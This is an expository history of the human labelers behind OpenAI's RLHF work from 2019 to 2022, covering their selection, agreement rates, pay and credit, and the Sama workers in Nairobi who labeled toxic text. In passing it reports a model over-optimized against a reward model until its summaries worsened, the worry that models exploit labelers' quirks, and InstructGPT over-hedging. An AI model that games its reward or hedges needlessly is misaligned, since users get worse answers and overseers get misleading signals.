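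The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even when the text expressed a positive attitude. The labelers evidently followed this rule consistently enough for the reward model to learn it. The language model was soon writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The instruction was reasonable, and the fault lay entirely in the code.

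The researchers were asleep and noticed the failure only after the training run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers pull to stop production, so that any labeler could halt a failing run. This suggestion makes sense only if labelers were reading the output while the researchers slept, in which case they were in the best position to notice the failure but had no way to stop it.

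In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank Akshat Bubna, Shariq Hashme, and "many others" at Scale for help in gathering the labels. It isn't clear whether the "many others" include the freelancers, and nobody is named as a labeler.

### Batches, training and a chat room, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their mixed results mainly on data quality and planned to collect future labels in batches. Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, collected theirs in batches and also changed how they worked with labelers. OpenAI later reused much of this procedure for InstructGPT.

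The team defined a good summary as one its own members would call good, and hired labelers because it could not make all the comparisons itself. The researchers therefore began by comparing many summaries themselves, then discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers before drafting instructions for a larger group. Their guide for rating summaries included answers to questions that early labelers had raised.

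Labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives their number as about 80. They began with paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

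In the main task, a labeler read the summaries without seeing the Reddit post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The labeler then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally made video calls to individual labelers to talk through disagreements. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show labelers where their choices had differed. The team fired the lowest performers. It paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave labelers less reason to hurry.

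The project produced 64,832 comparisons. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this took thousands of hours of labelers' time, so the average comparison must have taken nearly two minutes or more. In 2017, contractors had taken three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips.

Besides comparing summaries, labelers rated them for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. They also made small edits to improve summaries, so that the researchers could test whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1 percent of the time. In another test, labelers judged summaries from models that the team had optimized more and more strongly against a reward model. Their judgments showed that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even as the reward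 model's predicted scores rose.

Stiennon and colleagues support their claim of better data mainly with rates of agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, plus or minus 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, plus or minus 4. These margins are one standard error, so the gap between the two rates may be due to chance. Both rates are for summaries written by one of the smaller models, which the researchers had labeled more than any others. Across the whole training set, the team estimates that labelers and researchers agreed about 73 percent of the time.

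These figures cannot be compared directly with those of 2019, because two people choosing between two summaries will agree half the time by chance. A rough correction is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected from guessing. The result is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. For Reddit summaries, the corrected agreement among researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, which suggests that the judgments were about equally hard in both years. Corrected agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or to 0.46 across the whole training set.

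The comparison isn't exact, since the samples differ and the 2020 rates leave out ties. But even if the 2019 main text is right and the appendix is wrong, the starting score is only 0.28. Some of the rise must come from selection, because labelers who too often disagreed with the researchers lost the work.

### Was managing labelers part of the technical advance?

The summaries were also much better. Labelers preferred those from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

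Stiennon and colleagues treat the new arrangements with labelers as a change of method. They list high agreement between labelers and researchers among the differences from the 2019 paper, alongside larger models, batch collection and algorithm changes. In its announcement, OpenAI includes monitoring agreement and giving labelers frequent feedback among the ways it "push[ed] the technique further". A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists the effort to get good data from labelers first among the main differences from earlier work.

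This doesn't establish that better-managed labelers produced the better summaries, because the team changed several things at once.

| Change | 2019 | 2020 | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percent |
| Starting point | Usually GPT-2 without training on summaries | A model already trained on human-written summaries | In 2019, copying of whole sentences on Reddit posts fell from 71 to 6 percent with this starting point |
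| Algorithm | One network chose words and estimated future reward | Separate networks | The 2020 team tested this change by itself |
| Timing of labels | Continuous, with answers in about half an hour | Large batches | None |
| Work with labelers | Through a vendor's interface | Training, chat room and regular feedback | None |

Of these, the starting point most weakens the case for crediting the labelers. The 2019 team had already tried starting from a model trained on human-written summaries, and labels from the same vendor then led to far less copying. The 2020 models might therefore have copied less even with labels collected in the old way.

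More comparison data is a less likely explanation. The 2019 model for Reddit posts used about 60,000 choices, in each of which a labeler picked the best of four summaries, while the 2020 total was 64,832 comparisons between two summaries. Doubling the data in 2020 raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least didn't improve the reward model, and their other attempts to filter the data generally made it worse. All the labelers had passed the same training and could use the same chat room, so the result shows that the weaker members of a trained group still supplied useful labels. It doesn't show what would have happened without the training, so it may not count against the importance of good labelers.

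The team did not run a proper test, which would have trained the same model twice, once on comparisons collected as in 2019 and once on comparisons collected as in 2020. Because good labels were expensive, it also did not test against a model trained on demonstrations that had taken labelers as much time as the comparisons.

A commenter on the newsletter draft objected that people with annotation experience already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact with labelers, and that other researchers used cheaper labor because they lacked the time and money to do otherwise. This is a good reason not to call the arrangement an invention. The project may still have depended on it, since a technical advance can depend on an old practice that few teams had the time and money for.

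The case that the new arrangements improved the evidence is stronger. In both projects, the same labor pool supplied the training comparisons and judged the finished models. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because a model can learn to exploit quirks in how people label. Labelers preferred their model's summaries to human-written Reddit summaries 96 percent of the time, but the researchers did not believe the model's summaries were better. The 2020 model won by a much smaller margin, but the result was more convincing because the team had checked that labelers judged summaries roughly as the researchers did. Without the labeler training and the chat room, the researchers would have struggled to show how good the model was, even if neither improved the model itself.

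The researchers' standards still determined what counted as good. Stiennon and colleagues defend this for summaries but write that researchers' labels are probably not the right standard for tasks on which people disagree more deeply. They suggest that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers. Twenty-one of their labelers answered a voluntary survey, in which 45 percent gave their nationality as American and 30 percent as Filipino.

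### Thirty-six names and a citation

Stiennon and colleagues thank all their contractors for data "that was essential for training the models in this paper" and name 36 of them, from Emill Jayson Caypuno to Alfred Lee. Since OpenAI hired about 80 people, more than half are missing from the list. The researchers introduce it with "including" and don't explain how they chose the names. Some contractors may have asked to stay off it or left early. Even so, the 2020 acknowledgments name far more labelers than those of 2017, which name four, or those of 2019, which name none.

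Very little of this appears in later histories. In his historical chapter, Lambert cites the 2020 paper as "general summarization", first in a list of tasks to which researchers applied RLHF. The description is accurate, but it gives only the paper's subject and omits a change that its authors listed alongside larger models. His account of 2017 notes that people's choices between clips sometimes worked better than direct interaction with the environment, but it does not discuss cases like Enduro, where the contractors' own way of judging accounted for the better result.

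The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues includes more about the labelers, since its passage on agreement between labelers and researchers describes the 2019 and 2020 projects. The newsletter draft also covers the labelers prominently, but it is slightly wrong to contrast OpenAI's contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, because the labels for the 2019 paper came from Scale.

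## InstructGPT, 2022: what forty contractors supplied

The labelers of 2020 compared summaries, but for InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people who could judge almost anything its customers might ask for, from a story about a bear at the beach to a detailed reply to an email. It hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they wrote the project's first prompts and most of its demonstrations, ranked the models' answers, sorted prompts by purpose and judged the finished models.

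### Instructions that customers weren't sending

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a model that OpenAI announced in 2020 and offered to customers through an API, which let them send text to the model and get text back. Because GPT-3 only continued text, customers learned to write the beginning of a document for it to complete. Someone who wanted baby names might type a heading, then a numbered list starting with Alfred and Theo, and leave number three blank. OpenAI wanted to train a model on plain requests, but customers rarely sent these to GPT-3, so OpenAI asked labelers to make them up.

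Labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. For "plain" prompts, they could make up any task, as long as the tasks were varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The researchers could turn K examples into K training items, each time leaving one answer for the model to supply and showing it the other K − 1 examples. For "user-based" prompts, labelers wrote tasks based on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. A separate labeler first turned the applications into vague, general tasks so that the prompts wouldn't reveal anything about the applicants.

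Labelers supplied this material because no customers were using an instruction-following model yet. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on it and released a test version in January 2021. The prompts customers sent to that version supplied most of the later data.

Labelers may also have removed identifying information from the customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues write that "we filter" the training prompts for such information, but OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that "human annotators" removed it. A reader of the paper alone would probably assume that a researcher or a program did this.

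OpenAI still pays people to invent requests. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes Project Stagecraft, in which freelancers earn at least $50 an hour for producing training material about occupations such as farming and commercial flying. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), the project has 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, who each invent a persona, set goals and write prompts that simulate tasks from the job. The work resembles writing the user-based prompts for InstructGPT, but with about a hundred times as many people.

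### How many judgments

The three training sets drew on labelers to very different degrees.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

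Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts for demonstrations. That figure overstates how many tasks they thought up, because the researchers made several prompts from each few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of examples. The median demonstration answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Including those held back for validation, the demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, or very roughly 470,000 words.

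Rankings produced much more data. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so 4 answers yield 6 pairs and 9 answers yield 36. For about 33,000 prompts, this implies between 198,000 and 1.19 million pairs. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the exact number, but they write that the pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude, which suggests around 330,000. The researchers encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied and then dropped the ties, so a ranking could yield fewer pairs than the formula gives. Even the low estimate is about three times the 64,832 comparisons of 2020.

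Labelers made fewer decisions than there were pairs. A labeler who ranks nine answers decides the order of eight neighboring pairs, and the order of the other 28 pairs follows from those. By that measure, 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers each, without ties, contain between 99,000 and 264,000 decisions.

This redundancy caused a technical problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer appeared in K − 1 of them, and the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of a general pattern) after seeing the data once. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss:

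loss for one prompt = −(1/C) · Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), with C = K(K − 1)/2

Each pair from a ranking of 4 answers counted for a sixth of the prompt's loss, and each pair from a ranking of 9 counted for a thirty-sixth. The longer ranking took more work but had no more weight in training.

Before ranking the answers, a labeler scored each one from 1 to 7 and then answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it. The project used eleven such questions in total, including whether the answer invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment.

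During reinforcement learning, the model produced 256,000 answers to the customers' prompts, about eight for each. The standard for judging them came from only a few tens of thousands of rankings.

Labelers also sorted customers' prompts into ten kinds of use. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18 percent. Ouyang and colleagues use these figures, which depend on the labelers' reading of what users wanted, to argue that academic datasets don't reflect what people do with language models. Those datasets favor tasks with answers a program can check.

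### Twenty thousand hours

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published seven months after the January announcement of InstructGPT, reports that the model took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and that fine-tuning used less than 2 percent of the computing required for GPT-3's original training. The announcement gives a similar percentage but not the number of hours.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train on demonstrations and 60 to train with reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together, the two steps took 1.8 percent as much computing as training GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

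If 40 people shared the 20,000 hours equally, each worked 500 hours, or about twelve and a half full-time weeks. The published training and validation sets contain about 65,000 demonstrations and rankings, so if the hours covered nothing else, each item took about 18 minutes on average. That is believable, since one task could involve scoring and ranking nine answers. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether the estimate includes writing prompts, taking the screening test or judging the finished models, and any of these would lower the average.

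Neither figure is in dollars. At $15 an hour, the lowest rate that one American contractor's later account supports, 20,000 hours would cost $300,000. The computing would have cost as much only if GPT-3's original training cost about $17 million. The wage is a guess for most of the team, since many labelers lived outside the United States, and it excludes any vendor fees. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but the "less than 2 percent" figure covers only the computing.

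### Choosing the forty

OpenAI recruited labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Because customers' prompts could touch on sex, violence or politics, the researchers tested how candidates handled sensitive material. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared the marks and rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7.

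In the last part of the test, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. The researchers wanted a team that could recognize speech offensive to a wide range of groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic traits, so they asked about ability instead.

OpenAI's researchers looked for contractors with at least 75 percent agreement with their own marks and rankings and an average writing score of 6. They treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results. They kept the team small so that they could talk often with people who did the work full time, and they carried over the training and shared chat room from the summarization project.

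Information about the labelers themselves comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. The nationality percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh is counted as Southeast Asian. They probably counted it that way because the survey's list of ethnicities had a Southeast Asian category but no South Asian one.

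Later writers have generalized too far from these few replies. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) states, citing another article, that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals make up 50 percent of OpenAI's annotators. The figure probably comes from this survey of one project's labelers, in which eight of the 18 people who answered the nationality question, or 44 percent, were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Nobody outside OpenAI and its vendors knows the nationalities of the rest of the team or of everyone who has labeled data for the company since.

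The same 19 people answered questions about the job. Seventeen agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly and two were neutral. All were glad they had done the task, although six found it repetitive. These answers deserve some weight because they are the InstructGPT labelers' only published views as a group, but their employer asked the questions and roughly half the team didn't reply. Ouyang and colleagues don't report what anyone earned.

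### Whose preferences the model learned

The researchers repeatedly changed the labelers' instructions, dropping questions that hadn't worked and clarifying confusing passages. At first they asked labelers whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but they abandoned this question because labelers didn't know where a customer would use the answer and had to guess.

The most important change was in how labelers ranked conflicting goals. For the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to generally put truthfulness and harmlessness first, though a much more helpful answer could beat a slightly more truthful or harmless one when the stakes were low. Ouyang and colleagues explain that teaching a model when to refuse a request involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

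InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when a prompt asked for maximum bias, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. These faults reflect the instructions given to labelers rather than the labelers' taste, since labelers had been told to put the user's request first when choosing training answers.

The instructions to labelers may also have caused a smaller problem, excessive hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that labelers therefore favored hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. They didn't test this by training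 another model without the instruction.

In the introduction to the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that the model learns what certain people say they prefer, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not human values in any broader sense. They add later that these preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the fact that labeling was a paid job. OpenAI's customers had some influence too, because they sent most of the prompts. These customers weren't a cross section of the public either, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

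Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, argue that the labelers mainly transmitted the researchers' judgments. In their reading, the researchers selected people who already agreed with them, instructed those people further, and then trained the model on the result. The screening test supports this, since three of its four parts measured candidates against the researchers' marks, rankings or scores.

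The labelers had room to use their own judgment. The researchers accepted people who disagreed with them about a quarter of the time, and the trained labelers agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had one person label most comparisons. For a typical prompt, the reward model learned from a single labeler's ranking, and a colleague would have ordered about one pair in four differently. The instructions ended by telling labelers to use their best judgment. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested imagining which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and people can reasonably differ about that.

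Labelers had even more freedom when they wrote plain prompts, because the researchers asked only for variety. Nobody has published an analysis of the topics they chose, so it is impossible to tell how much their interests shaped the first model.

### Who preferred InstructGPT

The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The main chart shows how often labelers preferred each model's answers to those of a common baseline, a full-size GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations. The small InstructGPT model did better against this baseline than the original GPT-3 did. In a direct comparison of full-size models, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples.

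OpenAI changed how it described this result within the year. In January 2022 it wrote that "our labelers prefer" the small model's answers, and in August that the model "is preferred by humans". Lambert also uses "humans" in his short history of RLHF. The word makes the judgment of a few dozen people, whom OpenAI had hired and instructed, sound like the public's.

The evaluations also offer better evidence than the 2020 project did that the labelers' data made a difference. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They compared these models with the baseline, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the baseline's 29.8 percent of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8 percent of the time. Full-size InstructGPT,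 which had also learned from rankings, beat the baseline 73.4 percent of the time.

For the kinds of requests customers sent, a small set of purpose-made demonstrations improved the model more than a far larger set of academic examples, and adding rankings and reinforcement learning improved it further. The test favored the labelers' data in one respect, because some of their prompts imitated uses that future customers had described, but OpenAI had hired them partly to produce that match. A more serious worry, as in 2019 and 2020, is that the labelers who supplied the training data also judged the results and might have favored their own standards.

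Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the particular labelers who had supplied the training data. They recruited "held-out" labelers, who came from the same vendors but had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers in the groups used for training and 69.6 percent by labelers in the fifth group. Since guessing would get half right, about seven eighths of the accuracy above chance carried over to new people.

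This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of particular labelers, but it doesn't rule out quirks that most contractors on these platforms share, or effects of the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and want to see how the models do with broader groups.

The held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the labelers who had passed the test. The paper doesn't explain why. Screening for agreement with researchers may not make people agree more with each other, or the two groups may have judged different material. The figures don't show that OpenAI's selection produced an unusually uniform team.

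### Forty entries and one interview

At the end of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank their labelers, "without whom this work would not have been possible", and list them by name. The list has 40 entries but 39 different names, because Rachelle Froyalde appears twice. It covers roughly the whole team, whereas the summarization paper had named fewer than half of its labelers. Emill Jayson Caypuno is on both lists, so at least one labeler probably had experience from the earlier project.

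None of the labelers is among the paper's 20 authors. In its announcement, written for a wider audience, OpenAI thanks the labelers in almost the same words as the paper but doesn't name them. The announcement's acknowledgments do name the other authors and seven people listed under the communications team.

One name on the list, Alexej Savreux, reappeared in May 2023, when a 34-year-old of that name from Kansas City spoke to NBC News about training OpenAI's systems. Ingram (2023), in *The AI revolution is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour*, describes him as part of a "hidden army" of workers and writes that such work is usually anonymous, with the credit going to executives and researchers. The name is rare enough that this is almost certainly the same person. If so, OpenAI had credited him in a widely read paper more than a year earlier, but this had done little to make the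 work visible beyond readers of the acknowledgments.

Savreux had previously made sandwiches, hauled junk, worked as a custodian and done sound for theaters. The contract work paid $15 an hour or more, without benefits. According to The Internet Patrol, a website that summarized the interview, he found the work through an online posting, and it helped him out of homelessness, along with a job at a sandwich chain. He called himself and his colleagues "grunt workers" but said that "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT."

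The FLAN and T0 comparison gives that claim some support, at least for ChatGPT's predecessor. His testimony is less useful for working out who did what on InstructGPT. He described labeling photos, which InstructGPT didn't involve, and predicting what text an app should produce next, which could mean writing demonstrations or something else. NBC's other interviewee, Jatin Kumar of Austin, Texas, had been doing contract work for only about a year, so he probably started after the InstructGPT paper came out, and his name isn't on the paper's list.

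His pay has also been reported as the pay of other workers. TechSpot, reporting on the interview, wrote that OpenAI used more than a thousand contractors "paid $15 per hour". In the original story, which was based on two Americans, that figure was a minimum. Other people who worked on OpenAI's products earned much less, including the Kenyan workers in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, who labeled text for a toxicity detector and not for InstructGPT.

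## Sama in Nairobi, 2021 to 2022: safety labels for ChatGPT

In November 2021, two months before announcing InstructGPT, OpenAI began sending text to workers in Nairobi at Sama, a San Francisco vendor with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Their job, which differed from that of the InstructGPT labelers, was to read descriptions of violence, hatred and sexual abuse and assign each one to a category.

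The public learned of the work in January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, when Billy Perrigo published an investigation in TIME. He had read hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

### Three contracts, three teams

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. According to TIME, Sama divided some three dozen workers into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Later counts are higher. The Wall Street Journal podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) puts the number at about 50. Former workers who petitioned Kenya's parliament put it at 51, according to a Guardian report quoted in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* on Jerz's Literacy Weblog.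 At first the workers didn't know that OpenAI was the client or where the texts came from.

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. A worker labeling 250 would have just over two minutes for each passage, less than most people need to read 1,000 words, while a worker labeling 70 would have nearly eight minutes.

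OpenAI's payments to Sama allow a rough check on these figures. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour and said that the contracts came to about $150,000 because Sama canceled them early. That would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts, which would produce about 93,000 labeled passages at the pace Sama reported and between 200,000 and 333,000 at the pace the workers reported. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets, and Karen Hao, the reporter on the podcast, said the same in 2023. But in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), as quoted by Daily Maverick (2025), Hao writes of "hundreds of thousands" of descriptions. The smaller number fits Sama's account and the larger one fits the workers', but neither is conclusive, since several people may have labeled the same passage and some of the hours must have gone into checking. The project was large in either case, with about three fifths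 as many hours as OpenAI reported for InstructGPT.

Most of the workers were junior labelers, called agents. Sama paid them a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, about $70 in bonuses for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. TIME calculated that they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid near the top. It said the $12.50 an hour it received from OpenAI also covered benefits, infrastructure and supervisors.

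Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, later gave a lower figure of about $1 an hour, and sometimes less, in Alex Kantrowitz's profile for TheWrap, *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. An agent's basic salary works out at roughly 90 cents an hour, so Mathenge may have left out the bonus. Perrigo's figures are probably the most reliable because he saw payslips.

### The harm, and the end of the contracts

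All four workers told Perrigo the reading had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of abuse. A man on the violence team told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep. The four said counseling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep working. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

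The companies and the workers also disagree about why the project ended. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some of the images as C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it canceled all its work for OpenAI once its staff in East Africa raised concerns. OpenAI said that it had never wanted C4 images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the files.

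Four Sama employees recalled managers giving them a different reason, an earlier TIME investigation, published on February 14, into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. On February 17 Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work." The timing supports the employees' account, but the image pilot happened in the same month, so both reasons may be true. In a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, a Sama spokesperson gave a third reason, that the company had canceled the contract to concentrate on labeling images and video. This is less convincing because Sama didn't announce that wider change of business until January 2023.

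Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022. It moved most of the workers to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare employees such material, the team replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

### From a label to a filter

OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. It also said their work had helped remove toxic text from training data. One detector can do both jobs, and it can search far more text than people could read.

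*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published five months after Sama's last delivery, explains how OpenAI built such a toxicity classifier. The main text doesn't name Sama, so it is an inference that the Nairobi labels went into this model, but the categories and sources of text are similar. Hao says in *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, a Scientific American interview about her book, that the workers read material from the internet and text that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. Markov and colleagues used both kinds. For example, they had GPT-3 write descriptions of self-harm and extreme violence because they could find few public examples to start from.

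The researchers first defined five main categories, with levels of severity for some: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The violence category included threats to kill someone but not neutral accounts of violence in context. Labelers and OpenAI's auditors sometimes disagreed about borderline cases, so the researchers held regular sessions to discuss them and rewrite the instructions.

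Perrigo found a case of this kind in Sama's records. In March 2022 a worker was reading an explicit story in which a character is raped but later appears to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. A question like hers can change the definition of a category, and the worker who asks it then helps design the classifier as well as supplying data for it. The document contains no reply, and nothing in the record shows whether her question changed the definition.

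The classifier itself is a small language model whose last layer puts out eight probabilities, one for each main category and one each for the worst forms of sexual content, hate and violence. For a single category, write p for the model's probability and y for the worker's label, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The usual loss for such a label is

−[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

If the model gives a passage a 0.9 probability of being violent, the loss is about 0.11 when the worker marks it as violent and about 2.30 when the worker marks it as not violent. In the second case, training lowers the probability.

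Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, which makes labels expensive to collect. Only 3.4 percent of randomly chosen customer text fell into any of the categories. The researchers therefore had the latest version of the classifier score a large batch first, then sent labelers a mixture of random text, text scored as likely to be harmful, and text with the most uncertain scores. This method, called active learning, raised the share of harmful text to about 40 percent.

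The model therefore learned more from each hour of labeling, but the labelers read harmful text about twelve times as often. Markov and colleagues measured the gain for the model but not the effect on the labelers. The experiment used customers' text, so Sama's workers may have seen a different mixture, but their contracts were for labeling descriptions of abuse and violence.

The labels were also hard to check because harmful text was rare. Only 0.03 percent of the random text contained hateful threats or calls for violence, so a labeler who never used that label would be right 99.97 percent of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore rechecked ten passages that labelers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50 percent. If an auditor and a labeler disagreed, the auditor's answer counted as correct.

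The paper also has some evidence that the labels mattered. The researchers scored their models from 0 to 1 on how well they found harmful text without raising false alarms. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones scored 0.73 for sexual content and 0.09 for self-harm. After the researchers added 60,000 labeled passages from customers, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.62. Exposure to customers' text seems to explain only part of the gain, because the original model reached just 0.75 and 0.30 when the researchers gave it 100,000 customer passages without labels. Extremely graphic violence was an exception, with the model given unlabeled text scoring 0.51 and the one given labeled text scoring 0.44. The comparison shows the value of labels in general, and nobody has published how many of OpenAI's labels came from Nairobi.

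### The workforce in OpenAI's paper

In a short passage on the selection and welfare of labelers, Markov and colleagues write that vendors supplied people willing to do difficult work, that counselors vetted them beforehand, and that the labelers could opt out at any point. In the acknowledgments, they thank "data workers" for handling sensitive content and write that the project would not have been possible without them. They then thank nine other people by name for feedback.

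The main text doesn't give the number of labelers, the vendors, the countries or the pay. Ouyang and colleagues had listed 39 InstructGPT labelers earlier the same year. The difference may have good reasons, since some people wouldn't want their names permanently attached to this material and OpenAI may have had no list of Sama's employees. Neither reason would have prevented the researchers from reporting how many people did the work and where.

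The passage on welfare is also weak evidence of labelers' actual working conditions. In August 2022 the researchers stated as fact that labelers had mental health support and could opt out. Five months later, when TIME asked about Sama, OpenAI described similar protections as its "previous understanding." The paper may refer to other vendors, but if it refers to Sama, the researchers were probably repeating what the vendor had told them.

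### Safety labels and comparisons

Some accounts of the Nairobi project call it RLHF. In TheWrap, Kantrowitz describes how Mathenge's team sorted explicit text and then writes that in "a process called Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback," models improve as people label content. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a technical survey, makes the same assumption and cites the Kenyan wages as an example of the method's social costs.

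Sama's workers and the InstructGPT labelers were both paid to judge text for OpenAI, and the InstructGPT labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about harm. But the two groups' judgments took different forms and were used to train different models.

| | Safety label | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker reads | One passage, often from the internet | Two or more answers to the same prompt |
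| What the worker decides | Whether the passage belongs to a harmful category | Which answer is better |
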